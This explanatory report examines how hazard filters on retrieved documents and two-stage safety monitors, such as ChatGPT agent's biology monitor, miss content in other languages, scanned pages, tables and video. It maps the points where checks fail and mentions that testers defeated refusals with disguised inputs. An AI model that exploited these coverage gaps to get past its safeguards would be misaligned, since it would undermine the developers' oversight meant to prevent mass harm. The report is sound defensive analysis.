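# How hazard filters on retrieved documents miss other languages, file formats and media

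## What a retrieval hazard filter does

A language model draws on what it learned in training and on the text it is given to read before it answers. Retrieval adds to that text by fetching web pages, papers or files, so the model can discuss a paper that was not in its training data. Retrieval can also bring in dangerous technical material, including material that a developer deliberately kept out of training. Some developers therefore run a hazard filter, which is any automatic check that blocks, removes or escalates material that could help someone cause mass harm. These filters typically target material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

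Developers trained most of these filters on English prose. The web also contains papers in other languages, scanned reports, spreadsheets, diagrams and recorded lectures, and current models can use much of this material. Whether a filter detects hazardous content in those forms depends on what it checks and when.

### From question to answer

A user might ask a browsing model a harmless question, such as how factories remove caffeine from coffee beans. The model turns the question into a search query, and the search engine returns a list of addresses with titles and short extracts. The model picks one, such as a PDF from a food-science journal, and a fetch tool downloads the file. Software pulls the text out of the file and adds it to the model's context, the working text that also holds the conversation so far. Then the model writes its answer.

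A document can change considerably before it reaches the model's context. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a commercial tool that lets the customer block domains and cap the length of the returned text, cutting off the rest. A cap can cut papers short, since a typical research PDF is about 125,000 tokens (word fragments). The tool automatically extracts text from PDFs and returns an error for anything other than text or PDF. In a newer version, the model can also write code that discards parts of a page before the remainder enters its context. A filter that checks the whole file may therefore check different text from one that checks the context.

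Other products accept more kinds of content. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that takes images, data tables and code as well as web pages and PDFs, from up to 20 URLs per request. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that searches and interprets text, images and PDFs, and reads files the user supplies.

A developer can put a filter at any point on this path:

| Point on the path | The caffeine example | What a filter can read there |
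|---|---|---|
| User's request | The question about coffee beans | The user's words and the earlier conversation |
| Search query | "coffee decaffeination methods" | The model's wording of what to look for |
| Search results | A list of addresses | Domain names, titles, a line or two of each page |
| Fetched file | The journal's PDF | Everything in the file, figures included |
| Extracted text | The article's characters | Words and numbers, without the figures |
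| Model's context | Question and article together | The request paired with its source |
| Answer | A few paragraphs on decaffeination | What the user is about to receive |

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for a software library of safety checks, lists five places to install them and notes that checks on the user's input and the model's output are the most common. The library also offers a document check, which NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* places directly after retrieval. Google's tool acts earlier, running a moderation check on the document's address and returning an "unsafe" status if the address fails. Large developers combine several layers of checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes model refusals, system-level monitors and offline detection, so one layer may still catch what another misses.

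Screening a request differs from screening a document, because a request shows what somebody wants, while a document contains whatever its author put there, no matter who retrieves it or why. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much the two can differ, using 1,498 public web pages that bear on harmful requests. The pages ranged from arguments against the harmful act to direct help with it. The study ran the text of each page through Llama Guard 3, a guard model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The model flagged about a quarter of all the pages, and 39.4% of those that would help most directly with the harmful act. Not every unflagged page was a mistake, because many were safety warnings that a good filter should let through.

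In their second test, Nawal and colleagues used 577 pairs of a harmful request and a relevant page. The guard model flagged 97.1% of the requests alone, 45.6% of the pages alone and 86.1% of the pairs. They then kept the pages but replaced each request with a neutral instruction to summarise, so that only the page could trigger a flag. The rate for pairs fell to 35.0%, which shows that a combined check of this kind depends mostly on the request. The pages were English web pages, the form that suits a text filter best, so neither translation nor scanning can explain the low rates for pages.

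A filter on the answer has the advantage of reading what the user will get. When Nawal and colleagues applied the same guard model to answers, harmful answers from models with a fetch tool fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. But the guard model also wrongly flagged 21–25% of harmless answers, compared with 7–9% for the same models without retrieval.

A filter can check documents one by one without being slow. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, built a gate that examines each retrieved passage before the model reads it. The gate looks for hidden instructions to the model and fake pages rather than hazards, but a hazard filter could work the same way. It took 76 milliseconds per passage and wrongly flagged 4 of 186 benign pages. It also caught more attacks when it read a page's HTML than when it read the plain text, which suggests that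 text extraction can remove evidence a filter needs.

### How a filter reaches a decision

Suppose a company wants to keep cake recipes away from its model. The simplest filter is a keyword list that flags any document containing "flour", "sugar" and "oven". It takes very little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a page. But it would also flag a history of the sugar trade that mentions a baker's oven and a sack of flour, so developers often use keyword lists as a first step. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which screened training data rather than retrieved pages, sent a document to a trained classifier only if it contained more than two listed terms. It reports that about 92% of documents passed without further review.

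To train a small classifier, people label thousands of documents as cake recipe or not, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier never receives the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from similarities among the examples. Once trained, it runs quickly and uses little compute, but changing the policy means training it again.

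The third option is to give a large model the document and a written policy, and ask it to classify the document. *Watch the Weights* (2025), for example, includes instructions for a general-purpose model to label text "HP" if it concerned Harry Potter and "No HP" otherwise, including when it was about wizards or potions in general. A keyword list would struggle with that exception, but a large model can apply it from one sentence, which the developer can quickly rewrite. However, large models take time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive domains such as biology, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

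A trained classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the filter acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, in which the model estimates the probability that an email is spam and any email scoring above the threshold goes to the spam folder. In the cake filter, a wedding-cake recipe might score 0.95 and a recipe for sweet bread 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.8 flags only the wedding-cake recipe.

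Operators who worry more about misses than false alarms set the threshold low and accept that the filter will also flag some harmless material. Anthropic did this with the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5, which at launch blocked almost every biology question. Flagged requests go to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later version cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to better distinguish harmless questions from risky ones. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced false alarms only by increasing misses.

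### Counting the errors

Imagine 1,000 retrieved documents, of which 20 are truly hazardous. The filter flags 40.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 25 | 955 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly hazardous items that the filter flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous: 15 of 40, or 37.5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags: 25 of 980, or about 2.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a single number that is high only when both are high:

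F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.375 × 0.75) / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.50

Plain accuracy would mislead here. This filter gets 970 of 1,000 documents right, and a filter that flags nothing at all gets 980.

At a lower threshold, the filter might flag 18 of the hazardous documents and 98 of the harmless ones. Recall rises to 90%, but the false positive rate rises to 10%, precision drops to 15.5% and F1 drops to 0.26. Which setting is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Google recommends favouring recall when a miss is worse than a false alarm. That is usually the case for mass-harm material, though false alarms increasingly outnumber correct flags as hazards get rarer.

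One question can retrieve many documents, which raises the chance of a false alarm. At the first setting, if errors are independent, a user whose question draws on 20 harmless documents has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.974²⁰). If the filter drops only the flagged document, the user may never notice, but some systems refuse the whole request. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) placed up to 1,024 encyclopedia summaries in the context of models from six providers, and two providers' content filters rejected some of the largest requests. One paragraph was enough to get a 126,000-token request rejected, and the error message did not identify the paragraph.

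### Coverage gaps

The five hazardous documents that the filter missed might be borderline cases, scattered at random. Or the 15 that it caught might all be English prose, and the five misses all scans or foreign-language papers. Recall is 75% either way, but in the second case it is 100% for English prose and zero for the rest, and adjusting the threshold is unlikely to help much. The second case is an example of a coverage gap, which is content that the model can use but the filter cannot recognise.

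For example, a cake recipe in English calls for flour, sugar, butter and eggs, and every kind of filter described above can process those words. In Swahili the ingredients are *unga*, *sukari*, *siagi* and *mayai*. The English keyword list matches none of them, and a classifier trained on English examples may return a nearly meaningless score, even though a multilingual model can read the recipe without trouble.

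Next, somebody scans the English page. The resulting PDF is an image with no text layer, the machine-readable characters that most PDFs store, so simple text extraction gives the text filter an empty string. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can still read the recipe. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters, would give the filter something to check if it ran before the filter.

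In the last version, a baker narrates the recipe on video, saying "now fold this in" while the quantities appear on screen. A model that accepts video can combine the speech with the images, but a text filter might receive only the title and description.

The gap always depends on both the model and the filter. Neither Google's fetch tool nor Anthropic's accepts video files, so the model can't use the baker's video through either tool, and the filter's inability to check it creates no gap. With languages, the gap is a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* includes tests of how far the model's accuracy falls between English and several low-resource languages, which have little digital text and little labelled training data. A weak filter matters less in languages where the model also works poorly, so the size of the gap depends on how much more the filter's ability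 declines than the model's.

There is reason to expect models to read more formats than their filters do, because companies advertise wider input as a feature. Google's *URL context tool for Gemini API now generally available* promotes Gemini's ability to follow tables in linked PDFs and analyse charts and diagrams, but the guard models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* are text-only. Developers don't have to pair these two products, but anyone who puts a text-only guard in front of a model that reads images has to convert the images to text first or leave them unchecked.

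No one in these examples was trying to evade the filter. The cook wrote in Swahili because her readers speak it, and a library scanned the page because it had only the paper copy. Nawal and colleagues also worked with authentic, unmodified pages and no attacker. Deliberate disguise is a separate problem and needs a different test. OpenAI's outside testers got past some of the deep research model's refusals with deliberately disguised inputs, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A developer can estimate ordinary gaps by sampling documents as they occur on the web and comparing recall across languages and formats. But an adversary adapts to whatever the filter catches, so a figure from such a sample is at best an upper limit on the filter's performance against someone trying to beat it.

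## Deep Ignorance: an English keyword filter and the open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for training data rather than retrieved pages. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published the paper in August 2025 and revised it in 2026. They removed documents on certain areas of biology from a training set, trained language models on the rest, and measured what the models failed to learn.

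The design still matters for retrieval. Developers who filter training data usually give few details, but this team released its code, and anyone who wanted to screen millions of web pages with little compute might well build something similar. Like many text filters, it relies on the assumption that hazardous documents are typed, in English, and full of recognisable technical terms.

The team used proxy content, which is harmless or already public material similar enough to hazardous material to test a filter. It came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on background knowledge related to biological weapons. The set comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

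### The two stages

The first stage is a keyword list. A large language model extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from the proxy papers, then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178. According to the main text, the list came from all 24,453 papers, but an appendix gives only the 15,231 in the training portion as the source.

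Software then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the 410 million documents in the main training phase passed on keywords alone, leaving roughly 35 million that did not. The paper gives the cut-off as "two or more" terms in some places and "more than two" in others.

The second stage is a classifier that the team built on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits long documents into chunks, scores each chunk, and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This threshold is so low that even weak signs of hazardous content in one chunk are enough to flag the document.

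The share of documents removed depended on where the team used the second stage. "Annealing" in the table is a shorter final phase of training on higher-quality text, including many scientific papers.

| Version of the filter | Removed from main training | Removed from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: keywords alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: keywords alone, with the classifier added for annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
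| Extra weak: both stages in both phases, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

Running both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model, and the weak version added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went to generating extra examples to train the classifier. The keyword search took so little computation that the team didn't count it.

On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the team added more varied web documents. A first stage needs high recall more than high precision, because the classifier can clear documents flagged by mistake but never receives the ones the list misses. The weak filter still removed many harmless documents, including a news story about oil prices and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19.

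The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. The evidence that the filter caught most of the relevant documents is indirect. On a version of the WMDP-Bio questions that hides the answer options from the model, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the model trained with the strong filter scored 24.4%, and the model trained with the weak filter scored 26.8%. Guessing would give 25%. Average scores on general knowledge barely fell with the strong filter and rose slightly with the weak one. Anthropic has also tested a training-data filter, with broadly similar results.

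### Documents that never reach the classifier

The team worried that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers would fail to recognise the same knowledge elsewhere, so they had a language model rewrite each proxy paper as an article, a lecture transcript and an exam. This added about 46,000 examples to the training portion and widened the range of writing styles, but the additions were all text, and the team notes that the classifier learned only from English.

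That limit made sense because the main training set, DCLM, is an English-language web collection and the models accept only text. The filter could not have checked a scanned page with no text layer, but the model could not have learned from it either. Both received the same characters, so any gap in the filter's coverage would have been small.

A model with a search tool may be able to use a paper in Portuguese or a scanned page. *Deep Ignorance* did not test its filter on other languages, scans or data tables, so what follows is inference from the design.

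Suppose a similar filter for documents on decaffeination has a list that includes "caffeine", "decaffeination" and "Coffea arabica", the Latin name of a coffee plant. A Portuguese paper would say *cafeína* and *descafeinação*, so only the Latin name would match, and the paper would fall short of a cut-off of two matches. The team's real list includes Latin species names, abbreviations and product names, many of which are the same in other languages, so some foreign papers would probably reach the classifier. The share would vary by language, and papers in other scripts would probably produce fewer matches.

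A scan that reaches the keyword search as an empty string would always pass. The filter can also miss a table, even when software can read every character. A spreadsheet from a decaffeination experiment might have columns headed "S1", "T" and "P", followed by 500 rows of numbers. The explanation of those codes is in the accompanying paper, so the spreadsheet alone may contain no listed terms. The filter can miss molecules and genetic sequences written in scientific notation for a similar reason.

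A better classifier would not fix these misses, because the two stages form a chain:

recall of the whole filter = share of hazardous documents that reach stage two × share of those that the classifier flags

If 98% of hazardous English papers reach the classifier and it flags 95% of those, the filter catches about 93%. If only 10% of hazardous Portuguese papers reach it, the filter can catch at most 10%, even with a perfect multilingual classifier. To catch more, a developer would have to change the first stage, for example by translating the keyword list or running OCR before the keyword search.

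A retrieval filter could also escalate any document in which it finds little readable English. The keyword stage treats a document with no matches as harmless. The recall figures support that for English papers, but a lack of matches in an empty string is no evidence either way. Escalating these documents would send much more material to the second stage, which would then need to handle other languages and images.

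Unfamiliar languages can also cause false alarms. The annealing data included many translation exercises, and the team suspects these led to some wrongful removals because the classifier was trained only on English. The same filter could therefore miss most foreign-language hazards at the first stage and flag too many harmless foreign-language documents at the second.

### The open-book test

The team also tested whether a filtered model could use hazardous knowledge that someone else supplied. They took 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. A model received only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and the abstract as well in the open-book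 version.

EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance* compares the open-book test to perfect retrieval, with no noisy, misleading or conflicting text. Filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book test. The team suggests that the small remaining difference may arise because the best answers draw on both the model's learned knowledge and the text in its prompt.

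The result shows that removing knowledge from a model's training does little to stop it from using that knowledge when a retrieved document supplies it. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because each model was given one short passage containing the answer and only had to choose among four options. Claude was instructed to write difficult questions that required solid background knowledge, but small models with little biology training did well, so many of the questions could probably be answered by finding the right sentence.

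The team then added circuit breaking, a form of extra training that shifts a model's internal activity away from its normal pattern when it reads text on the target topic, but not when it reads harmless text. The shift keeps the model from making proper use of the text, whether it came from a user or a search tool. Filtered models with circuit breaking had trouble answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

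This protection is easy to remove from a model whose weights are public. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, and none of the models withstood a combination of further training on the proxy papers and the open-book test. The protection could last longer in a hosted product, where users normally can't alter the weights. But the experiment used typed English abstracts, so it doesn't show whether circuit breaking would work as well on a translated paper or a page image.

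### Unlearned models with search tools

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model through further training, called unlearning. Two studies from 2026 tested unlearned models with search tools and found seemingly opposite results.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models forget facts about public figures or the Harry Potter books. They then connected the models to web search, Wikipedia and local databases of biographies and book passages. The table gives scores on questions about the forgotten material, so a lower score means better forgetting.

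| Model and material | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Original, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B, public figures | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

For the larger model, tools erased almost all the effect of unlearning. Chen and colleagues then added a second round of training, in which models practised with simulated tools and lost points for seeking or revealing the forgotten facts. This cut the larger model's score with tools from 86.0 to 33.8, while its score on related facts it was meant to keep rose from 80.7 to 85.7. The smaller model still scored 47.5 on public figures. A model trained this way may still leak a fact that a tool returns explicitly, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding controls on the tools themselves, and a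 retrieval filter is one such control.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used 200 invented authors and made models forget ten of them. Their search tool covered a fixed collection of local profile pages. Across six unlearned models, adding the tool lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7% to 12.9%. The average score on the authors they were supposed to remember also fell, from 34.9% to 17.3%, so the first drop doesn't show that search helps models forget.

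The tool seems to have disrupted the models' answers in general. The versions of Qwen3-8B returned nothing for 24–58% of questions. One question was about an author called Raven Marais, but the answer described the childhood of someone called Simon Makoni. Poor search skills may largely explain these failures, because the models did much better when software placed stored records directly in the prompt, which raised their average score on the remembered authors to 56.8%. Lin and colleagues warn that the low scores limit what anyone can conclude about recovering answers through tools.

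Design differences help explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues supplied databases that contained the answers, and their smaller model's score on related public-figure facts rose when it had tools, so the tools clearly worked. It is unclear whether the search tool in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* could have returned the forgotten facts. According to a figure caption, the profile store held no record of the forgotten author, but the main text describes a collection covering all 200 authors. The study also didn't test the original models with search, so it can't separate the effect of unlearning from the effect of an awkward tool.

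The two studies also scored responses differently. For public figures, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the reference answer appeared in the response, with no penalty for extra words. Lin and colleagues used word-level F1, which penalises extra words. If a 40-word response includes all 10 words of a reference answer, it scores 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second. Models that become wordier when they have search results could therefore appear to improve in the first study and decline in the second.

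The results from Chen and colleagues, which are consistent with the open-book test, are the better guide to a capable browsing model, since such a model can usually operate its search tool. Both studies show why a developer might want a retrieval filter, but not how well one would work, because neither used hazardous material or put a filter in front of the tools.

### Whether to filter retrieval at all

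*Deep Ignorance* gives a reason not to worry too much about retrieval. If a model can find dangerous material with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Filtering can also block legitimate research, and it takes computing power. It only helps where the developer controls the tools, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to an unfiltered search engine.

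Other safeguards may also make a document filter less necessary. The guard model that Nawal and colleagues tested caught nearly all harmful requests without checking any retrieved pages. But a request filter can't help when the request looks harmless and the search returns dangerous material.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that the content of retrieved documents affects how safely models answer. Models gave unsafe answers much less often when the documents lacked the requested information than when they contained it, although sometimes still more often than with no documents at all. Irrelevant, safe documents produced the safest answers. A filter that removed documents containing the requested information could therefore prevent many unsafe answers, but probably not all.

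The argument about direct search is strongest when the model only repeats what a page says. The open-book questions are close to that case because they were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. A good score on them doesn't show that a model gives people more help than the abstract would.

The argument is weaker when the document is hard to use. A search engine can find a paper in a language the user doesn't read, or a table whose codes are explained in another file, but the user still has to make sense of it. A capable model can translate the paper, match the codes to their meanings and combine the results with other sources. The case for filtering retrieval is therefore strongest for these documents, which are also the ones an English keyword filter is most likely to pass unchecked.

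Retrieval can also give some people more access than others. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could keep knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses out of a model's weights and put it in a database that only trusted users' models can search. A vaccine researcher could then get help that an anonymous user couldn't. But this would achieve little if the anonymous user's model could find the same papers on the open web, so the company would still need to filter ordinary searches.

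## ChatGPT agent: a two-stage monitor in a browsing product

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can search the web, operate a browser, run code and open files from a user's connected accounts. Like the *Deep Ignorance* filter, its biological monitor starts with a check that uses little compute and follows it with a more careful one, but it checks live conversations instead of training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives accuracy figures for both stages and explains how the company tested them.

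Web access can make a model more useful for dangerous work as well as harmless work. When OpenAI released its deep research model in February 2025, it warned that its models might give more detailed answers if they could search the web and reason about the results. An outside test of ChatGPT agent offers some support for this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, chose ten hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Where search was little help, the two performed about equally. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model.

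OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It decided to act as though the agent could, and applied the safeguards its policy requires for that level of capability.

### How the monitor works

A small, fast topic classifier flags content related to biology. Flagged content goes to a reasoning monitor, a larger model that compares the response with a taxonomy of biological hazards and determines whether the user can safely see it. The taxonomy's most serious category is weaponisation, which covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose might be to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't equip anyone to do laboratory work.

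A similar monitor for cake recipes would first check whether a text is about food, and then whether it is a cake recipe. The first check is much easier. The keyword stage in *Deep Ignorance* needed several specialised terms to escalate a document, but a topic classifier only has to identify the subject, and a caption or a few Latin species names might be enough for that. It should therefore handle unfamiliar material better, though it still has to recognise some part of the document.

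Screening by topic first also saves computing power. Based on the published accuracy figures, if 2% of the agent's traffic concerned biology, the topic classifier would pass about 2.6% of all traffic to the slower model.

### What the monitor checks

According to OpenAI, the system covers all of the agent's traffic and runs more than once per turn, checking what the user writes, the agent's external tool calls and the final answer. OpenAI does not say whether the system also scans the pages the agent fetches.

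Whether the monitor screens the pages the agent retrieves depends partly on what "external tool calls" means. Programmers usually use "tool call" for the request a model sends, such as an instruction to open an address, and the page comes back separately as the tool's result. Under that definition, the monitor would check the search query and the address but not necessarily the page. But OpenAI may be using the term more loosely. FAR.AI, a safety research group that spent 40 hours testing the agent, found that the agent's safeguards relied heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use, which could include checking the pages that come back.

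If it does screen them, the format matters too. The agent has a text browser and a visual browser, so the same article can reach it as text or as an image. A text-only monitor would need OCR to check the image, and OpenAI doesn't specify what the monitor receives.

OpenAI also blocks the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. This block works equally well for every language and file type because it depends only on the address. However, it doesn't stop the agent from opening a hazardous paper on an ordinary journal's website.

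### What the accuracy figures measure

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponisation and seriously helpful dual-use content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on prompts and model outputs that represented the product's normal traffic, each labeled as biology or not biology. It chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology content, so the recall of 0.960 largely reflects that choice. The trade-off is lower precision. About 26 of every 100 items the classifier escalated weren't about biology, though the reasoning monitor can still clear them.

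The labels were synthetic, which usually means that another model assigned them. If that model failed to recognise biology in some language, it would have labelled the text "not biology", and a topic classifier that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct. The test could therefore hide gaps in the classifier's coverage of other languages.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor's recall on more typical hazardous conversations is probably higher than the 0.838 measured on this test.

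The monitor's precision of 0.647 is harder to interpret, because precision depends on the share of test cases that were hazardous, which OpenAI doesn't give. If half were hazardous, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless cases, but if only a fifth were, it wrongly flagged about 11%.

Both tests used text from users and models, so neither is a good guide to how the monitor would perform on documents. The guard model that Nawal and colleagues tested did far better on harmful requests than on the related web pages.

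### The ceiling set by the topic classifier

As in *Deep Ignorance*, the second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so the whole monitor's recall on hazardous material can't exceed the topic classifier's.

Multiplying the two published recalls gives a rough illustration:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

This would mean that the system catches about 80% of hazardous content, but OpenAI did not measure that figure. The two recalls come from different test sets and measure different things. The topic classifier's recall of 0.960 covers all biology, including school homework, and hazardous biology might be easier or harder to recognise. The 0.838 comes from unusually difficult cases.

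Multiplying the recalls also assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. Suppose both recalls held for the same 1,000 hazardous items. The topic classifier would miss 40, and the reasoning monitor, if it checked everything, would miss 162. If the 40 were all among the 162, the system would catch 838 items. If there were no overlap, it would catch 798. On these assumptions, the topic classifier lowers the share of items caught by at most four percentage points, a small loss given that it spares the slower model most of the traffic.

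The monitor could miss much more in a particular language or format, and an average can hide this. Suppose 2% of biology content consists of scanned pages and the topic classifier misses every one. It could still reach an overall recall of 0.960 by catching 98% of the rest. The monitor would catch none of the scanned pages, and only a breakdown by format would reveal the problem, but OpenAI gives a single recall for each stage.

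However, the ceiling applies to each check separately, and the monitor checks more than one thing in a turn. A hazard it misses in a document may become recognisable later.

### What screening the answer can catch

Suppose a user uploads a scan of a Swahili cake recipe and asks, "What does this say?" An English food classifier would find nothing about food in the question, and it couldn't read the scan. But the model transcribes the recipe and translates it into English, so its reply contains a list that begins with flour, sugar and butter. The classifier can recognise that list as food, and the reasoning monitor can identify it as a cake recipe.

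Unscreened documents don't necessarily leave a product unprotected. Readers usually want the answer in a form that is easy to understand, which is often easy for a filter to check as well. The model's reasoning may also put a document's content into words before the answer appears. FAR.AI considered monitoring the reasoning more robust than monitoring only the final output, because the reasoning can also reveal what the model intends.

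Answer screening helps less when the answer is in the same language or format as the document. A cook who asks in Swahili will normally get a reply in Swahili, so the model's ability to translate doesn't help a monitor that handles Swahili poorly. The agent can also produce spreadsheets and slides, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether "final model output" includes their contents.

The monitor can also act too late. The agent shows users some of its work as it goes, and OpenAI acknowledges that hazardous information could briefly appear there even if the monitor later blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers the risk limited because it doesn't expect this information to be detailed enough to act on.

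A user could also collect harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions. OpenAI thinks this risk is low, based on an experiment with people who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took hour-long quizzes on biological threats, using either the agent or ordinary resources such as search engines. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. The experiment tested the whole product, including the model's own refusals. OpenAI designed it to detect only a large effect, so the results can't rule out a modest one.

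Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also tried to get past the safeguards, always with tools such as web browsing available. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. These testers were looking for jailbreaks, so their results are of little help in estimating how often the monitor misses an ordinary foreign-language paper.

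### When the model's refusals fail

The monitor and other safeguards only have to stop what the model doesn't refuse. Without the monitor, the model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from biosafety experts and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic.

A more recent report, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), compared versions of the same OpenAI model with and without its biological classifiers. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused the hazardous requests in one benchmark. Every version with full production safeguards refused them throughout the assessment. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the classifiers.

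The classifiers therefore made up for a serious lapse in the model's training, at least on that benchmark. If the same lapse had reached users, neither the model's training nor the classifiers would have given much protection in languages or formats that the classifiers covered poorly.

OpenAI trains its models' biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that one trick is less likely to defeat both. But separate training wouldn't help much with a language that was scarce in both sets of training data.

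### What developers disclose about retrieved content

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a newer version of the two-stage monitor, which covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. The topic stage now uses several classifiers and escalates content if any of them flags it. This can considerably raise the maximum share of hazardous content that the monitor can catch. If one classifier misses 4% of hazardous content and another misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.4%. But if the second misses everything the first does, both miss 4%, and adding the second doesn't help.

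Some of the new classifiers check the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and writes text. This might narrow coverage gaps, because a model that handles Swahili well may represent a Swahili recipe internally in much the same way as an English one. A classifier trained on English examples could then recognise both. A developer would have to test how well this works across languages and formats.

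OpenAI now reports how the two stages perform together, which couldn't be worked out from the ChatGPT agent figures. The test data came from real traffic, internal investigations and synthetic examples, but the description doesn't mention languages or file types. In a separate test, SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. That test covered only requests, so it didn't measure how the monitor handles a hazardous document retrieved after a harmless question.

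Descriptions of other products place checks at different points. OpenAI checks both the inputs and the generated outputs of its GPT-Live voice models, and aims to match the protection of its text models. Google and Anthropic describe controls on addresses and domains in the manuals for their fetch tools.

| Product | Checks or controls that the developer describes |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | User messages, external tool calls and final output; a block on certain websites |
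| GPT-6 Astra | Messages in the conversation; the model's internal activations |
| GPT-Live | Inputs and generated outputs |
| Google's URL context tool | A moderation check on the document's address |
| Anthropic's web fetch tool | Domain blocks chosen by the customer |

None of these descriptions makes clear whether a hazard filter reads the full text of a fetched page. "Messages in the conversation" could include retrieved text, since many systems pass a tool's result to the model as a message.

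Developers may also have safeguards that they don't describe. OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on the ChatGPT agent safeguards, leaving out details that might help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw the monitor's policy text and reasoning, which the public can't see. A table of recall by language could also help attackers by showing them which languages the monitor handled worst.

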